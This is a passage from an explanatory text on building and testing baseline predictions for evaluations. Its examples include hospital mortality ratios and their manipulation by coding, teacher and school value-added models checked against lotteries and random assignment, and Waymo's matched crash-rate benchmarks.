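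The same bias can arise even when every record is accurate. Emergency patients are usually very ill, but some hospitals admit many people with minor problems as emergencies, partly to meet waiting-time targets. The model then predicts too many deaths at those hospitals, which makes them look better than they are. Lilford and Pronovost (2010), in *Using hospital mortality rates to judge hospital performance*, give the example of diabetes being more dangerous in Glasgow than in Four Oaks, an area near Birmingham. Adjusting for the average effect of diabetes would then predict too few deaths among Glasgow's diabetic patients. Age and sex are safer features because they don't depend on which hospital the patient goes to.

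Mohammed and colleagues looked for this problem at four hospitals in the English West Midlands with HSMRs from 88 to 143. They started from the Dr Foster Unit's predicted risk for each patient, then tested whether any feature affected deaths at these hospitals differently than the model assumed. The difference was not significant for sex or deprivation, small for age, and large for emergency admission. Even after the model adjusted for emergency admission, being an emergency patient raised the odds of death by 38% to 355%, depending on the hospital and the year.

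The Charlson index also had different effects in different hospitals, probably in large part because they recorded diagnoses differently. The hospital with the lowest HSMR recorded the most diagnoses per patient and had the highest average Charlson score, 1.54 compared with 1.17 overall. But its share of emergencies, lengths of stay and raw death rate did not suggest that its patients were sicker. The differences in the index's effect faded as all four hospitals began to record more diagnoses.

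Aylin, Bottle and Jarman (2009) replied for the Dr Foster Unit in *Monitoring mortality*. They accepted that poor recording affects the ratios but said the size of the effect is what matters, and that the example with a ratio of 202 was extreme and artificial.

The figures from the four hospitals partly support this reply. Patients whose stay began and ended on the same day made up 10.4% to 20.4% of emergency admissions. About 4.6% of them died, compared with 10.7% of other emergency patients. At those rates, moving from the lowest share of same-day patients to the highest would reduce the death rate among emergency patients only from 10.1% to 9.5%. This is far too little to explain the gap between HSMRs of 88 and 143.

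Mohammed and colleagues also acknowledge that no statistical test can separate a difference in recording from a difference in care. One of their four hospitals, Mid Staffordshire, had an HSMR of 127 and later faced a public inquiry into its care. The study is good evidence that the ratios can mislead, but it doesn't show that these hospitals were as good as their neighbours.

### Too few preventable deaths

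Most people who die in hospital would have died even with excellent care, so preventable deaths may be too few to change the hospital standardised mortality ratio (HSMR) much. Suppose 6% of deaths are preventable, and a typical hospital's rate of preventable deaths is 40% above or below the average. That shifts its HSMR by 6 × 0.4, or 2.4 points. If HSMRs typically differ from the average by about 9 points, preventable deaths account for (2.4/9)², or about 7%, of the variance.

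Girling, Hofer and colleagues (2012), in *Case-mix adjusted hospital mortality is a poor proxy for preventable mortality*, used a model of this kind with values from published research. They calculated what proportion of the hospitals with the highest 2.5% of ratios would also be among the worst 2.5% for preventable deaths. If 6% of deaths are preventable, the proportion is at most 9%. If 15% are preventable, it could reach 30%.

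A hospital picked at random would be among the worst 2.5% only 2.5% of the time, so a high ratio is some evidence of a problem, though weak. The test is also strict, because a hospital can be worse than average without being among the worst 2.5%.

Hogan and colleagues compared the ratios with doctors' judgements of individual deaths. Experienced doctors read the records of 100 randomly chosen deaths at each of 34 English trusts and judged that 123 of the 3,400 deaths (3.6%) were more likely than not to have been avoidable. A ten-point higher HSMR was associated with an increase of only 0.3 percentage points in the share of deaths judged avoidable (95% confidence interval −0.2 to 0.7).

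That is much smaller than it would be if all the excess deaths were avoidable. In that case, if 3.6% of deaths were avoidable at a trust with an HSMR of 105, the share at a trust with an HSMR of 115 would be 12%. A rise of more than eight points is far outside the confidence interval, so most excess deaths in these trusts were probably not avoidable.

The exact share is less certain. When two doctors reviewed the same death, they agreed only moderately often, and some reviewers may have been reluctant to criticise colleagues. But reviewers could have looked up each trust's ratio, which would have made the link look stronger than it was.

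Death ratios should work better where care has more effect on whether patients survive. Lilford and Pronovost suggest using them for risky procedures that depend heavily on technical skill, such as heart surgery. Hogan and colleagues would limit them to conditions that often kill and for which good clinical data exist.

### Adjusting for harm that the care caused

A hospital's baseline should leave out anything the hospital's own care has changed. Suppose 5% of patients without an infection die, compared with 25% of those with one. A hospital admits 1,000 patients, none of them infected. At a typical hospital, 20 of the 1,000 would catch an infection during their stay and 54 would die. This hospital has poor hygiene, so 100 catch one and 70 die.

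If the model leaves out infections, E is 54 and O/E is 1.30, which correctly shows 16 extra deaths. If the model includes infections, the 100 infected patients count as harder cases, so E rises to 70 and O/E falls to 1, which hides the extra deaths.

Hospital analysts need to know which illnesses a patient had on arrival because, as Scott warns, a diagnosis made during the stay may reflect an avoidable complication. Similarly, a patient may need palliative care only because of a serious medical error, so counting that patient's death as expected would excuse the error.

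One solution is to use measurements taken soon after arrival. *Index Blood Tests and National Early Warning Scores* describes a model for emergency patients based on their first routine blood tests and a standard score for vital signs. Hospitals might give two identical unconscious stroke patients different diagnoses, such as a stroke and a faint, but the patients' blood results would normally be the same. These measurements are also hard to manipulate, but they should be taken as early as possible because treatment can change them within hours.

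### Recording patients as sicker

A hospital can lower its ratio by preventing deaths or by raising E. Recording more illnesses raises E without helping any patient. This is called *upcoding* when the extra entries exaggerate how ill patients are, but extra entries can also be honest. In the example of North and South, South would get a fairer ratio by recording the illnesses it had missed.

A single type of entry, the palliative-care code, can substantially lower a hospital's HSMR without changing who dies. Suppose a hospital has 1,100 deaths and 1,000 expected deaths. If the code raises a patient's predicted risk from 20% to 60%, adding it to 400 patients raises expected deaths by 160, to 1,160, and the HSMR falls from 110 to 95. If every hospital did this, the advantage would disappear once analysts refitted the model, so a hospital gains only by using the code more than others do.

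CHKS (2011), a company that compares hospitals' performance, reports that palliative-care coding in English trusts averaged 16.4% in 2010/11 but ranged from under 2% to 39%. Some of this variation is legitimate, since some hospitals admit more dying patients than others. But Scott describes Canadian hospitals that moved their HSMRs from very bad to very good within 12 months just by recoding palliative patients.

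The SHMI avoids this problem by making no adjustment for palliative care. NHS England's *SHMI palliative care coding contextual indicators* (2026) attributes this choice to variation in recording, and instead publishes each trust's palliative-care figures alongside the ratio. But without the adjustment, trusts caring for many dying patients can look worse than they are. HSJ's *Trusts blame high SHMIs on poor coding* reports that more than half of the trusts with poor results on the new indicator blamed coding, especially of palliative care. Since May 2024, the SHMI has excluded hospices run by general hospital trusts, which should remove part of the problem.

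A falling ratio is therefore poor evidence of better care unless E is also known. Jacques, Fotheringham and colleagues (2013), in *Did hospital mortality in England change from 2005 to 2010?*, found that the SHMI for England fell from 112 to 85 over about five years. Deaths fell by only 5%, so most of the fall in the ratio came from a rise in expected deaths. E must have risen by about 25%, while admissions rose by 8%. Patients may have been sicker by the end of the period, or hospitals may have recorded their illnesses more fully.

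The ratio can also rise without any increase in deaths. Mohammed and Stevens (2013), in *A Simple Insightful Approach to Investigating a Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio*, studied a trust in Shropshire whose HSMR rose from 99 to 118 in a year. They plotted observed and expected deaths separately and found that observed deaths were stable, so the rise must have come from a fall in expected deaths. The Health Foundation, a British health charity, likewise says that anyone reporting a change in HSMR should give both numbers.

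### Turning away hard cases

Refusing high-risk patients improves the observed-to-expected ratio (O/E) only when the person choosing the patients can see a danger that the baseline misses. If the baseline is right, O and E fall together and the ratio doesn't improve.

Suppose a model gives each of 100 surgical patients a 10% risk of death. The surgeon can see that 20 of them are frail, with a true risk of 30%, and that the other 80 have a risk of 5%. The model is right on average, since about 10 of the 100 would die. If the surgeon refuses the frail patients, expected deaths (E) are 8 and observed deaths (O) are about 4, for an O/E ratio of 0.5. An equally skilled colleague who operates on only the 20 frail patients has an E of 2 and an O of about 6, for a ratio of 3.

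The refused patients may also go without an operation they need. Their deaths won't count against the surgeon, so a ratio can improve while patients as a group do worse.

Mid Staffordshire's HSMR fell from 127 to 90. Scott says most of the fall happened before the hospital had completed any substantial remedial work, and attributes it to changes in coding and to "patient deselection". Hospitals can also lower their HSMR by discharging dying patients, because it counts only deaths in hospital. The SHMI is harder to influence this way because it includes deaths up to 30 days after discharge.

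### Ratios as a prompt for investigation

Supporters of death ratios argue that death matters to everyone, that the data are cheap, and that publishing the results makes unsafe hospitals improve faster than they would on their own. Dr Foster Intelligence, which published the English ratios, presented them in 2007 as an effective way to compare hospitals' safety and quality.

A more modest defence is that a high ratio can tell regulators where to look. The King's Fund, a British health think tank, says mortality indicators have occasionally helped identify hospitals with serious failures of care. It compares them to a smoke alarm, which is a good reason to check the kitchen but doesn't prove there is a fire.

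Mid Staffordshire is the best-known example, and people disagree about what it shows. Lilford and Pronovost accept that a high death rate led the regulator to investigate. Scott says that the trust's HSMR had been high for years, that whistleblowers among staff and patients drew public attention to it, and that 21 other hospitals with similar ratios escaped scrutiny. By 2009 the ratio was falsely reassuring. Straight Statistics' *The coding maze* says that Dr Foster's guide that year listed the trust among the five most improved hospitals, at about the time the regulator called it "appalling".

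Lilford and Pronovost also object that an official investigation is a penalty. Investigators who expect to find faults will usually find some, and other hospitals might look just as bad under the same scrutiny. This is a strong argument against starting with a public inquiry, but a weaker one against a hospital privately checking its records and reviewing a sample of deaths. The smoke-alarm defence is therefore most convincing when the first response to a high ratio is private and needs few resources.

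Official guidance now takes a similar view. The *Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI)* publication calls the indicator a "smoke alarm" and says it is not a measure of quality of care. A trust with a high ratio should investigate, and one with a normal or low ratio shouldn't assume its care is good. NHS England's *About the Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI)* adds that nobody should use the indicator to rank trusts, and that its method is under review.

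The latest results suggest that the alarm responds to more than chance. Five of the 11 trusts above their expected range in the year to March 2026 had also been above it the year before, and seven of the eight below their range had also been below it. If trusts fell outside their ranges only by chance, perhaps one in each group would have done so two years in a row. Lasting differences in care could explain this pattern, but so could lasting differences in patients or record-keeping.

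A change in record-keeping can also raise a trust's SHMI. Some trusts now report same-day emergency patients in a separate dataset that the SHMI doesn't use, and the official notes warn that this may raise their ratios. Such patients rarely die, so removing them may lower expected deaths by more than it lowers observed deaths. A trust whose SHMI has just risen should check whether it has made this change before looking for a decline in care.

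## Testing a baseline model

A baseline model can match past totals and still be wrong about the cases an evaluator cares about. This can happen, for example, when the model is built from hospital records that lack severity data. The easiest tests use data the analyst already has. The most convincing test compares the model's predictions with what happens when someone assigns cases at random.

### Accuracy on unprotected cases

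The first test is to predict the outcomes of cases that had no intervention and that the analyst did not use to build the model. Suppose the baseline for document review is authors rechecking their own work, with predicted miss rates of 20% for easy faults and 90% for hard ones. The organisation has 400 other unreviewed documents to test it on:

| Difficulty band | Documents | Predicted failures | Actual failures |
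|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 200 | 40 | 52 |
| Hard | 200 | 180 | 168 |
| All | 400 | 220 | 220 |

The model's predicted total is exactly right, but its prediction for each difficulty band is off by more than two standard deviations. If the true failure rates are 26% for easy documents and 84% for hard ones, Reviewer A's 90 easy and 10 hard documents would have produced 31.8 failures without a reviewer, while the model predicts 27. Reviewer B's 20 easy and 80 hard documents would have produced 72.4, while the model predicts 76. The model therefore underestimates how many failures A prevented and overestimates how many B prevented.

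The test cases should also differ from the training cases as much as the cases the model will be used on. If the model has to predict next year's failures, the analyst should test it on the most recent months instead of a random sample from the whole period.

A model that is accurate in every band may still be wrong about the protected cases. If the unreviewed documents are the ones the organisation considered safe, the model can pass this test and still predict too few failures for the reviewed ones.

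### Swapping models

Another test is to refit the baseline with different features or a different method and see whether the conclusion changes. Hospital rankings often changed when researchers switched severity scores, while teacher rankings have been more stable under this kind of test.

Education researchers use *value-added models*, which predict each pupil's test score from earlier scores and background, then credit the average difference between actual and predicted scores to the teacher or school. Value added is observed minus expected, the reverse of E − O, because high scores are good. *Teacher Effects on Student Achievement and Height* (Bitler, Corcoran and colleagues, 2021) summarises several studies that estimated value added with different models. As long as the model included pupils' earlier scores, the choice of other features changed teachers' rankings only modestly. Comparing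 teachers only with colleagues at the same school changed the rankings more, but this comparison also removes real differences between schools' staff.

Agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right, because they may all lack the same information. In *Leveraging Lotteries for School Value-Added*, Angrist, Hull and colleagues (2017) estimated the value added of 51 Boston schools with two models, one that predicted scores from earlier scores and one that measured growth in scores. In both, the typical difference between schools was about 0.2 standard deviations of pupils' scores, compared with 0.5 without adjustment. But when the researchers tested the estimates against admission lotteries, they found that both models were biased by similar amounts.

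### Outcomes the intervention cannot affect

A *placebo test* applies the same model to an outcome that the intervention cannot have changed. Any effect that appears must come from chance or a flaw in the comparison.

Bitler and colleagues applied a value-added model to the heights of more than 360,000 New York City pupils aged about 9 to 11, whose schools measured them every year. The model predicted each child's height from the previous year's height, age, sex, ethnicity and other features, in the same way that such models predict test scores. Being assigned to a teacher one standard deviation better at "adding" height appeared to make a child of about nine 0.22σ taller, or roughly two-thirds of an inch. The corresponding effects on test scores were 0.29σ for maths and 0.26σ for English.

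Part of this was chance variation from small groups. To measure it, the researchers randomly shuffled pupils among teachers 499 times and refitted the model each time. The shuffled data typically gave a spread of about 0.05σ in teachers' height effects, so this kind of chance variation explains less than a tenth of the variance in the effects estimated from the real data.

Sorting could also have explained the height effects, since a teacher who always got fast-growing children would seem to make them grow. However, only about 10% of schools showed signs of grouping classes by earlier height, compared with more than 60% for earlier maths scores. A teacher's height effect in one year also didn't predict the same teacher's effect in the next, with a correlation between −0.17 and zero, compared with 0.44 to 0.59 for maths.

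The best explanation is noise shared by a whole class in a single year, such as an error in how the school measured that class. A model with one year of data per teacher can't tell this apart from the teacher's own effect. Shrinkage doesn't remove it either, unless the formula allows for it. For a class of n pupils, the usual formula multiplies a teacher's estimate by

σ²(teacher) / [σ²(teacher) + σ²(pupil)/n]

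and the better one multiplies it by

σ²(teacher) / [σ²(teacher) + σ²(class) + σ²(pupil)/n]

Suppose teachers and class-level shocks each have a variance of 0.02, and pupil-level luck adds 0.0125 to the variance of the average for a class of 20. The simpler model counts the class variance as part of the teacher variance, so it keeps 0.04 / 0.0525, or 76%, of each estimate. The better model counts only the teacher variance, so it keeps 38%. With several years of data, the researchers could estimate the class variance from how much a teacher's results changed between years. The spread in height effects then fell to zero in most versions of the model, while the effects on test scores were still 0.09σ to 0.20σ.

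Nearly all of the height effect was therefore noise, and shuffling pupils could not reproduce most of that noise. School districts rarely use the better model, partly because they want a new rating for each teacher every year. The model also treats a real but temporary change in someone's teaching as noise.

The height test is weak evidence about whether schools give some teachers more promising pupils, because academic promise has little to do with height. A placebo outcome is most useful when the suspected bias would affect it. According to Bitler and colleagues, the economist Jesse Rothstein used such an outcome in 2010 when he tested whether pupils' *future* teachers appeared to affect their present progress. Several common models produced such effects. Future teachers cannot affect present progress, so schools must have been assigning pupils using information that was missing from the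 models. Later researchers have questioned how reliable this test is.

### Random assignment of teachers

If teachers are randomly assigned to classes, differences between the classes' later scores are due to the teachers and to chance. In *Estimating Teacher Impacts on Student Achievement*, Kane and Staiger (2008) used random assignment to test value-added models in Los Angeles. They first estimated teachers' value added from four earlier years of non-experimental data. Head teachers then drew up class lists for pairs of teachers, and the district decided at random whether to swap the lists. The experiment covered 78 pairs of classes and 3,194 pupils.

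If a model is right, two teachers whose estimates differ by 0.10σ should have new classes whose scores differ by 0.10σ. The models that used earlier scores passed this test, with no statistically significant bias. The best one explained just over half of the differences that teachers made during the experiment. Unadjusted end-of-year scores also predicted which teachers would do better, but exaggerated the differences between them.

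This is good evidence for value-added models, although 78 pairs are too few to rule out a modest bias. Head teachers also had to confirm that they would be equally happy if the two teachers in a pair swapped class lists, so the experiment couldn't test classes that schools reserve for particular teachers. *Have We Identified Effective Teachers?* describes a larger project that also randomised teachers, because its earlier tests had relied on statistical adjustment. According to Bitler and colleagues, it found the same thing.

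Raj Chetty, John Friedman and Jonah Rockoff ran a much larger test in New York without randomising anyone. When teachers moved between schools or year groups, they compared the change in pupils' scores with the change predicted by the teachers' value added. In *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, Rothstein (2017) reports that scores rose by 0.96σ for every 1σ predicted, so the prediction was almost exactly right on average. Rothstein got 1.03 with the same method in North Carolina. Bacher-Hicks, Kane and Staiger also found the forecasts unbiased in *Validating Teacher Effect Estimates Using Changes in Teacher Assignments in Los Angeles*.

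But Rothstein found that the teacher moves failed a placebo test. Pupils' scores from the year *before* they met the new teachers also rose, by 0.14σ for every 1σ predicted. The new teachers couldn't have caused that, so better teachers must have tended to arrive with better-prepared pupils. Other researchers confirmed the pattern in New York and Los Angeles, and suggested that it arose because the value-added estimates use the same test scores. Rothstein replied that the pattern also appears in predictions based only on pupils' backgrounds.

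Rothstein traced most of the problem to classes that the original analysis had left out, and put the corrected figure at about 0.85 instead of 0.96. The two sides still disagree about what this means. An error of 15% matters little to a district deciding whether teachers differ in quality, but it matters more to a teacher who gets unusual classes every year, because that teacher's error may be much larger than the average.

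### Lotteries for school places

Many Boston schools admit students by lottery when they have too few places. Angrist and colleagues used lotteries at 28 schools, with 8,718 applicants, to check their value-added models. Suppose winning a place raises the estimated value added of the school a child attends by 0.10σ on average. If the estimates are right, the winners should later score 0.10σ higher than the losers on average. The ratio of the actual gain to the predicted gain is the *forecast coefficient*, which should be 1.

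The coefficient was 0.86 for the model based on earlier scores and 0.95 for the growth model, and neither was significantly different from 1 at the 5% level. But errors at different schools can cancel out in an average. When the researchers tested every lottery's result together, they rejected both models (p < 0.001), because many schools' results were further from the predictions than chance would explain. Without the lotteries for charter schools, which are publicly funded but run independently, the coefficients fell to 0.55 and 0.68.

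In the model based on earlier scores, the bias had a standard deviation of 0.18σ across schools, nearly as large as the 0.22σ for schools' true effects. Weak schools tended to look better than they were and good schools worse, because weaker schools tended to get stronger pupils than the model expected. The researchers also checked whether the models failed only because lottery applicants benefit from a school more or less than other pupils do. Both models still failed when they let schools' effects differ by pupils' background and earlier scores, and when they fitted the models to lottery applicants alone.

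They corrected the bias by combining the two kinds of evidence. A lottery estimate is unbiased but noisy, while a value-added estimate is precise but biased. In a simplified version, with the average school and the average bias both set to zero, the best estimate for a school is

w × (lottery estimate) + (1 − w) × r × (value-added estimate)

Here r is the share of a difference in value-added estimates that reflects a real difference between schools. In Boston, r was 0.64. The weight w is larger when the school's lottery had more applicants. Suppose a school's value-added estimate is 0.30σ and its lottery estimate is 0.10σ, with a standard error of 0.15σ. With the Boston figures, w is about 0.54, so the combined estimate is 0.54 × 0.10 + 0.46 × 0.64 × 0.30, or about 0.14σ.

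Lotteries at other schools also show how far to trust the value-added estimate for a school without one. This assumes that the bias in that school's estimate is typical of schools with lotteries. Among the lottery schools, bias had no clear connection with a school's popularity, which supports the assumption but doesn't prove it.

The corrected estimates cut the average squared error by 30%, but the uncorrected ones were still useful. In simulations, replacing the school that the uncorrected estimates ranked worst with an average one raised its pupils' scores by 0.24σ. Using the corrected estimates raised scores by 0.32σ, and perfect knowledge would have raised them by 0.37σ.

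The same team later used lotteries to improve the baseline. In Denver and New York, families list the schools they want, and a computer matches pupils to places, mostly using random numbers to break ties. In *Credible School Value-Added with Undersubscribed School Lotteries*, Angrist, Hull and colleagues (2024) calculated each pupil's chance of an offer from each school and added those chances to the model. Pupils with similar chances have usually applied to similar schools, so adding the chances captures some of what families know but test scores miss. Bajons and Kook's second regression, which models who takes each shot, uses similar information.

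| Model for middle-school maths | Forecast coefficient (standard error) | p-value, joint test |
|---|---|---|
| Boston, earlier scores | 0.86 (0.08) | below 0.001 |
| Denver, earlier scores | 1.12 (0.11) | 0.07 |
| Denver, earlier scores and offer chances | 1.12 (0.10) | 0.28 |
| New York, earlier scores | 0.93 (0.04) | 0.14 |
| New York, earlier scores and offer chances | 0.99 (0.04) | 0.21 |

A small p-value is evidence of bias. The new model passed in both cities, but so did the older one at the usual 5% threshold, so the bias in Boston doesn't seem to be universal. The later tests also put schools into 20 groups, which could hide errors that cancel out within a group. A district with lotteries should probably run its own test instead of relying on another city's result.

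### Repeating a trial without its control group

Researchers can also take a finished randomised trial, replace its control group with people from elsewhere, and check whether statistical adjustment reproduces the trial's result. The economist Robert LaLonde did this in *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data* (1986), using a trial of a 1970s American programme that gave temporary jobs to people who struggled to find work. He drew the replacements from national surveys and applied the standard methods of the time. Many of the estimates were far from the trial's, and a researcher without the trial would have had no reliable way to tell which were accurate.

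*Causal Effects in Nonexperimental Studies* (1999), by Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba, reanalysed a subset of the men. In the trial, the programme raised these men's yearly earnings by about $1,800. A raw comparison with one of the surveys made them look about $15,000 worse off, because most people in the survey had steady jobs. Dehejia and Wahba matched participants to survey members with a similar estimated chance of being in the programme, and got close to the trial's result. Jeffrey Smith and Petra Todd then showed in *Does Matching Overcome LaLonde's Critique of Nonexperimental Estimators?* (2005) that this success depended heavily on which men were in the subset.

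Later reviews suggest when the two approaches are likely to agree. *Nonexperimental Versus Experimental Earnings Impacts* (Steven Glazerman, Dan Levy and David Myers, 2003) reviewed studies of job programmes and found that errors in the nonexperimental estimates were often large enough to affect policy. The errors tended to be smaller when the comparison group came from the same local labour market and the analysis included earlier earnings. *Three Conditions under Which Experiments and Observational Studies Produce Comparable Causal Estimates* (Thomas Cook, William Shadish and Vivian Wong, 2008) covered a wider range of programmes and found good agreement when researchers knew how people had got into the programme, or compared similar local groups with similar earlier results.

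Value-added models have some of these advantages, since they compare pupils in the same city and use their earlier scores. A baseline for document review would be more credible if it came from similar documents in the same organisation rather than from another company's records.

Modern methods still need such checks. In *LaLonde (1986) after Nearly Four Decades*, Guido Imbens and Yiqing Xu found that current methods give similar answers to each other when the groups overlap well. They warn that this agreement doesn't make the answers right, and recommend placebo tests.

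### How strong a hidden factor would have to be

If an analyst can't rule out a hidden difference between cases, a *sensitivity analysis* can show how large that difference would have to be to change the conclusion. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues used this reasoning in *Smoking and Lung Cancer* (1959). Smokers were about nine times as likely as non-smokers to get lung cancer. If smoking did nothing and a hidden trait explained all of the increase, the trait would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers, and nobody could name a plausible trait that was.

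For failure rates, the error from a hidden trait is

(extra chance of failure with the trait) × (difference in how common the trait is)

Reviewer B missed 30 faults, while the baseline predicted 41. To explain the whole gap, an average reviewer would have to miss 36.25% of the faults in B's 80 hard documents instead of 50%. Suppose half of all hard documents are badly organised, and the baseline doesn't record this.

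| Extra chance of missing a fault in a badly organised document | Share of B's hard documents that would have to be badly organised |
|---|---|
| 27.5 points | 0% |
| 40 points | 16% |
| 60 points | 27% |

If bad organisation adds less than 27.5 points, it can't explain B's result, even if B never got a badly organised document. An effect of 40 points could explain it, but only if B got far fewer badly organised documents than other reviewers did. An effect that large would also be close to the 45-point difference between easy and hard faults.

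A much smaller bias would make the result statistically insignificant. B's advantage is 2.4 standard deviations, so removing about two of the 11 failures prevented would bring it below the usual threshold. With an effect of 40 points, that would happen if 44% of B's hard documents were badly organised instead of 50%. An evaluator should therefore report both figures.

### Randomising and predicting together

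In a randomised trial, a wrong baseline can't bias the result, because its errors affect protected and unprotected cases equally on average. One group will usually get slightly harder cases by chance, but the analyst can use the baseline's predictions to correct for this and reduce noise.

Let Y be a case's outcome and p its prediction. Instead of comparing the average of Y in the two groups, the analyst compares the average of Y − bp, where b is a constant. The variance of this quantity is

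Var(Y) − 2b Cov(Y, p) + b² Var(p)

It is smallest when b = Cov(Y, p) / Var(p), which leaves

Var(Y) × (1 − r²)

where r is now the correlation between prediction and outcome. If r is 0.6, the variance falls by 36%, which is as good as running the trial with 56% more cases. Angrist and colleagues added pupils' earlier scores to their lottery comparisons for this reason. In the New York data on height, the correlation between one year's test scores and the next was 0.65 to 0.68. In a trial that randomised individual pupils, last year's scores alone would therefore cut the variance by 42% to 46%.

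The gain is smaller when outcomes are hard to predict. The football models have Brier scores of about 0.08, compared with 0.09 for giving every shot the same chance of a goal, so r² is only about 0.11. A trial of goalkeeping would still need nearly as many shots as it would without the model.

Like any baseline, the prediction must leave out anything the intervention could have changed, so it should use only information from before the random assignment. A poor prediction then adds some noise at worst, and only if the analyst chooses b badly.

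A trial can be useful even if it includes only some cases. If an organisation releases a random one in 20 of its documents without review, it can measure the effect of review directly by comparing them with the rest. The unreviewed documents also cover every kind of case, so the organisation can test its baseline model on them before applying it to the reviewed ones. It could do this only where it can tolerate the faults that would get through.

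## Collision avoidance in cars and aircraft

Engineers who evaluate collision avoidance have to estimate expected failures (E) without a randomized trial, because it would be too dangerous to switch off collision warnings on a random sample of flights. They can use the crash rate of ordinary traffic in the same places and at the same hours, or replay dangerous encounters in a simulator with the protection removed. Evaluations of aircraft systems rely mainly on replay. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has used both methods.

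### Crash rates matched by place and hour

For a driverless car, a case is a mile of driving, and its difficulty is the chance that a human driver would crash on it. Some miles are much more dangerous than others. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, divide each county into map cells of about 1.27 square kilometres and calculate a human crash rate for each cell. If humans drove mₛ miles in cell s and had cₛ vehicles in crashes there, and Waymo drove wₛ miles there, then

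E = Σ wₛ × cₛ / mₛ

This is indirect standardisation, with the map cells as the kinds of case. Dividing E by Waymo's total miles gives the *benchmark*, the crash rate human drivers would have if they spread their miles across the map as Waymo did.

The human figure must count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a company's record counts each of its own vehicles that crashes. Police in the United States recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. According to Waymo's safety page, that is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. Using the 1.9 would make E more than 40% too low.

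Chen and colleagues, who all worked for Waymo, applied the formula to 21.9 million driverless miles up to June 2024. In San Francisco, matching by place raised the human rate for police-reported crashes by 38%, from 5.86 to 8.08 per million miles. The increase was 14% around Phoenix and 21% in Los Angeles. Matching can also lower the human rate, to the company's disadvantage. When Waymo's first driverless miles in San Francisco were mostly in the Sunset, a district with relatively few crashes, the matched rate was below the city average.

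The map method can't adjust for the time of day, because the traffic data give only a yearly average for each road. For San Francisco alone, Chen and colleagues made a separate adjustment using traffic and crash figures from 2016:

| Time of day | Share of Waymo's miles | Share of human miles | Police-reported crash rate (average = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 am to 6 am | 5.6% | 2.8% | 1.31 |
| 6 am to 9 am | 9.0% | 14.9% | 0.66 |
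| 9 am to 3:30 pm | 15.7% | 37.9% | 0.96 |
| 3:30 pm to 6:30 pm | 29.2% | 20.4% | 0.99 |
| 6:30 pm to 3 am | 40.5% | 24.1% | 1.25 |

Weighting the last column by Waymo's shares gives about 1.08, close to the published multiplier of 1.07. The correction is small, but the time bands are wide, and broad categories move a matched benchmark back towards the unmatched one. The band from 6:30 pm to 3 am, for example, combines the end of the evening rush with the hours after the bars close.

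### The July 2026 studies

In July 2026 Waymo announced two studies that use more detailed traffic data. One, summarised in Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal*, covers fatal crashes among human drivers in the 50 largest American urban areas. On ordinary streets, drivers in Memphis were involved in fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston. A national average would be about three times too high for Boston and three times too low for Memphis.

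The other study, *Do time of day and day of week matter* by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, matches by place, hour and day of the week together. It combined 2023 crash records with hourly traffic volumes for the counties around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Between midnight and 4 am, human crash rates were about 2 to 5 times the overall average on weekdays and 2.7 to 6.2 times at weekends. Human drivers who drove the same mix of miles as Waymo's cars would have 1.41 to 1.71 times the crash involvement of the overall human population.

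Compared with this matched population, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes with any injury over 127 million miles up to September 2025 (95% confidence interval 77% to 88%). The reduction was 86% for crashes that set off an airbag and 90% for crashes with a serious or fatal injury. Waymo estimates the difference at 359 injury crashes, 189 of them between 8 pm and 4 am.

These figures imply about 438 expected injury crashes and 79 observed. If the multiplier for injury crashes is between 1.41 and 1.71, an unmatched benchmark would predict 256 to 311, and the reduction would be 69% to 75%. So matching accounts for between a third and a half of the 359 crashes prevented, but the cars would look much safer than human drivers even without matching.

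It is less obvious that the night-time benchmark should be so high. Human crash rates rise after midnight partly because it is dark and other drivers are dangerous, which affects a driverless car too. They also rise because more of the drivers being counted are drunk or tired, which makes the comparison group worse without making the road harder for a sober driver. The extra crashes by drunk drivers belong in E if a Waymo ride replaces a drunk person driving home, but if it replaces a ride with a sober taxi driver, the benchmark is too high.

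A comparison with professional drivers would answer that objection, but Waymo says no public data cover taxi and ride-hailing drivers across a wide range of crash types. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) made a narrower comparison in San Francisco. Waymo had fewer crashes per mile than human ride-hailing drivers, while Cruise, a rival that has since stopped operating driverless cars, had significantly more. Waymo's results are therefore weak evidence about the safety of other companies' cars.

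The latest totals on Waymo's safety page cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. They show 82% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark (841 fewer) and 95% fewer crashes with a serious or fatal injury (55 fewer). This benchmark adjusts for place but not for hour, so the 841 isn't a simple update of the 359. Nearly half of the 841 comes from junctions, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes between vehicles, compared with an expected 404. The reduction in front-to-rear injury crashes was much smaller, from an expected 169 to 88.

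All these results come from Waymo's own studies, using mileage the company supplied. Outsiders can check much of the work because the crash reports are public and Waymo publishes its miles for each map cell. Both July studies also passed peer review. Unmeasured differences in difficulty still remain within a cell and hour, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. In 2024, for example, the cars didn't operate in heavy fog or rain, although such weather was uncommon in the cities they served.

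### The insurance institute's study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body backed by American insurers, made its own comparison. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, counted 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. The table multiplies the human rate in each area by Waymo's mileage there:

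| Area | Waymo's miles (millions) | Human crashes per million miles | Expected (E) | Observed (O) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 4.63 | 131 | 31 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 2.40 | 38 | 25 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 4.01 | 21 | 6 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 3.48 | 1.9 | 2 | +4% |
| All | 50.0 | | 192 | 64 | −67% |

The total here is 67% instead of the published 68% because the published figure uses one human rate for all four areas, and that rate reflects where people drive rather than where Waymo does. Waymo's slightly higher crash rate than humans in Austin is uninformative, because one crash fewer would have put it 48% below the human rate there and one more would have put it 55% above.

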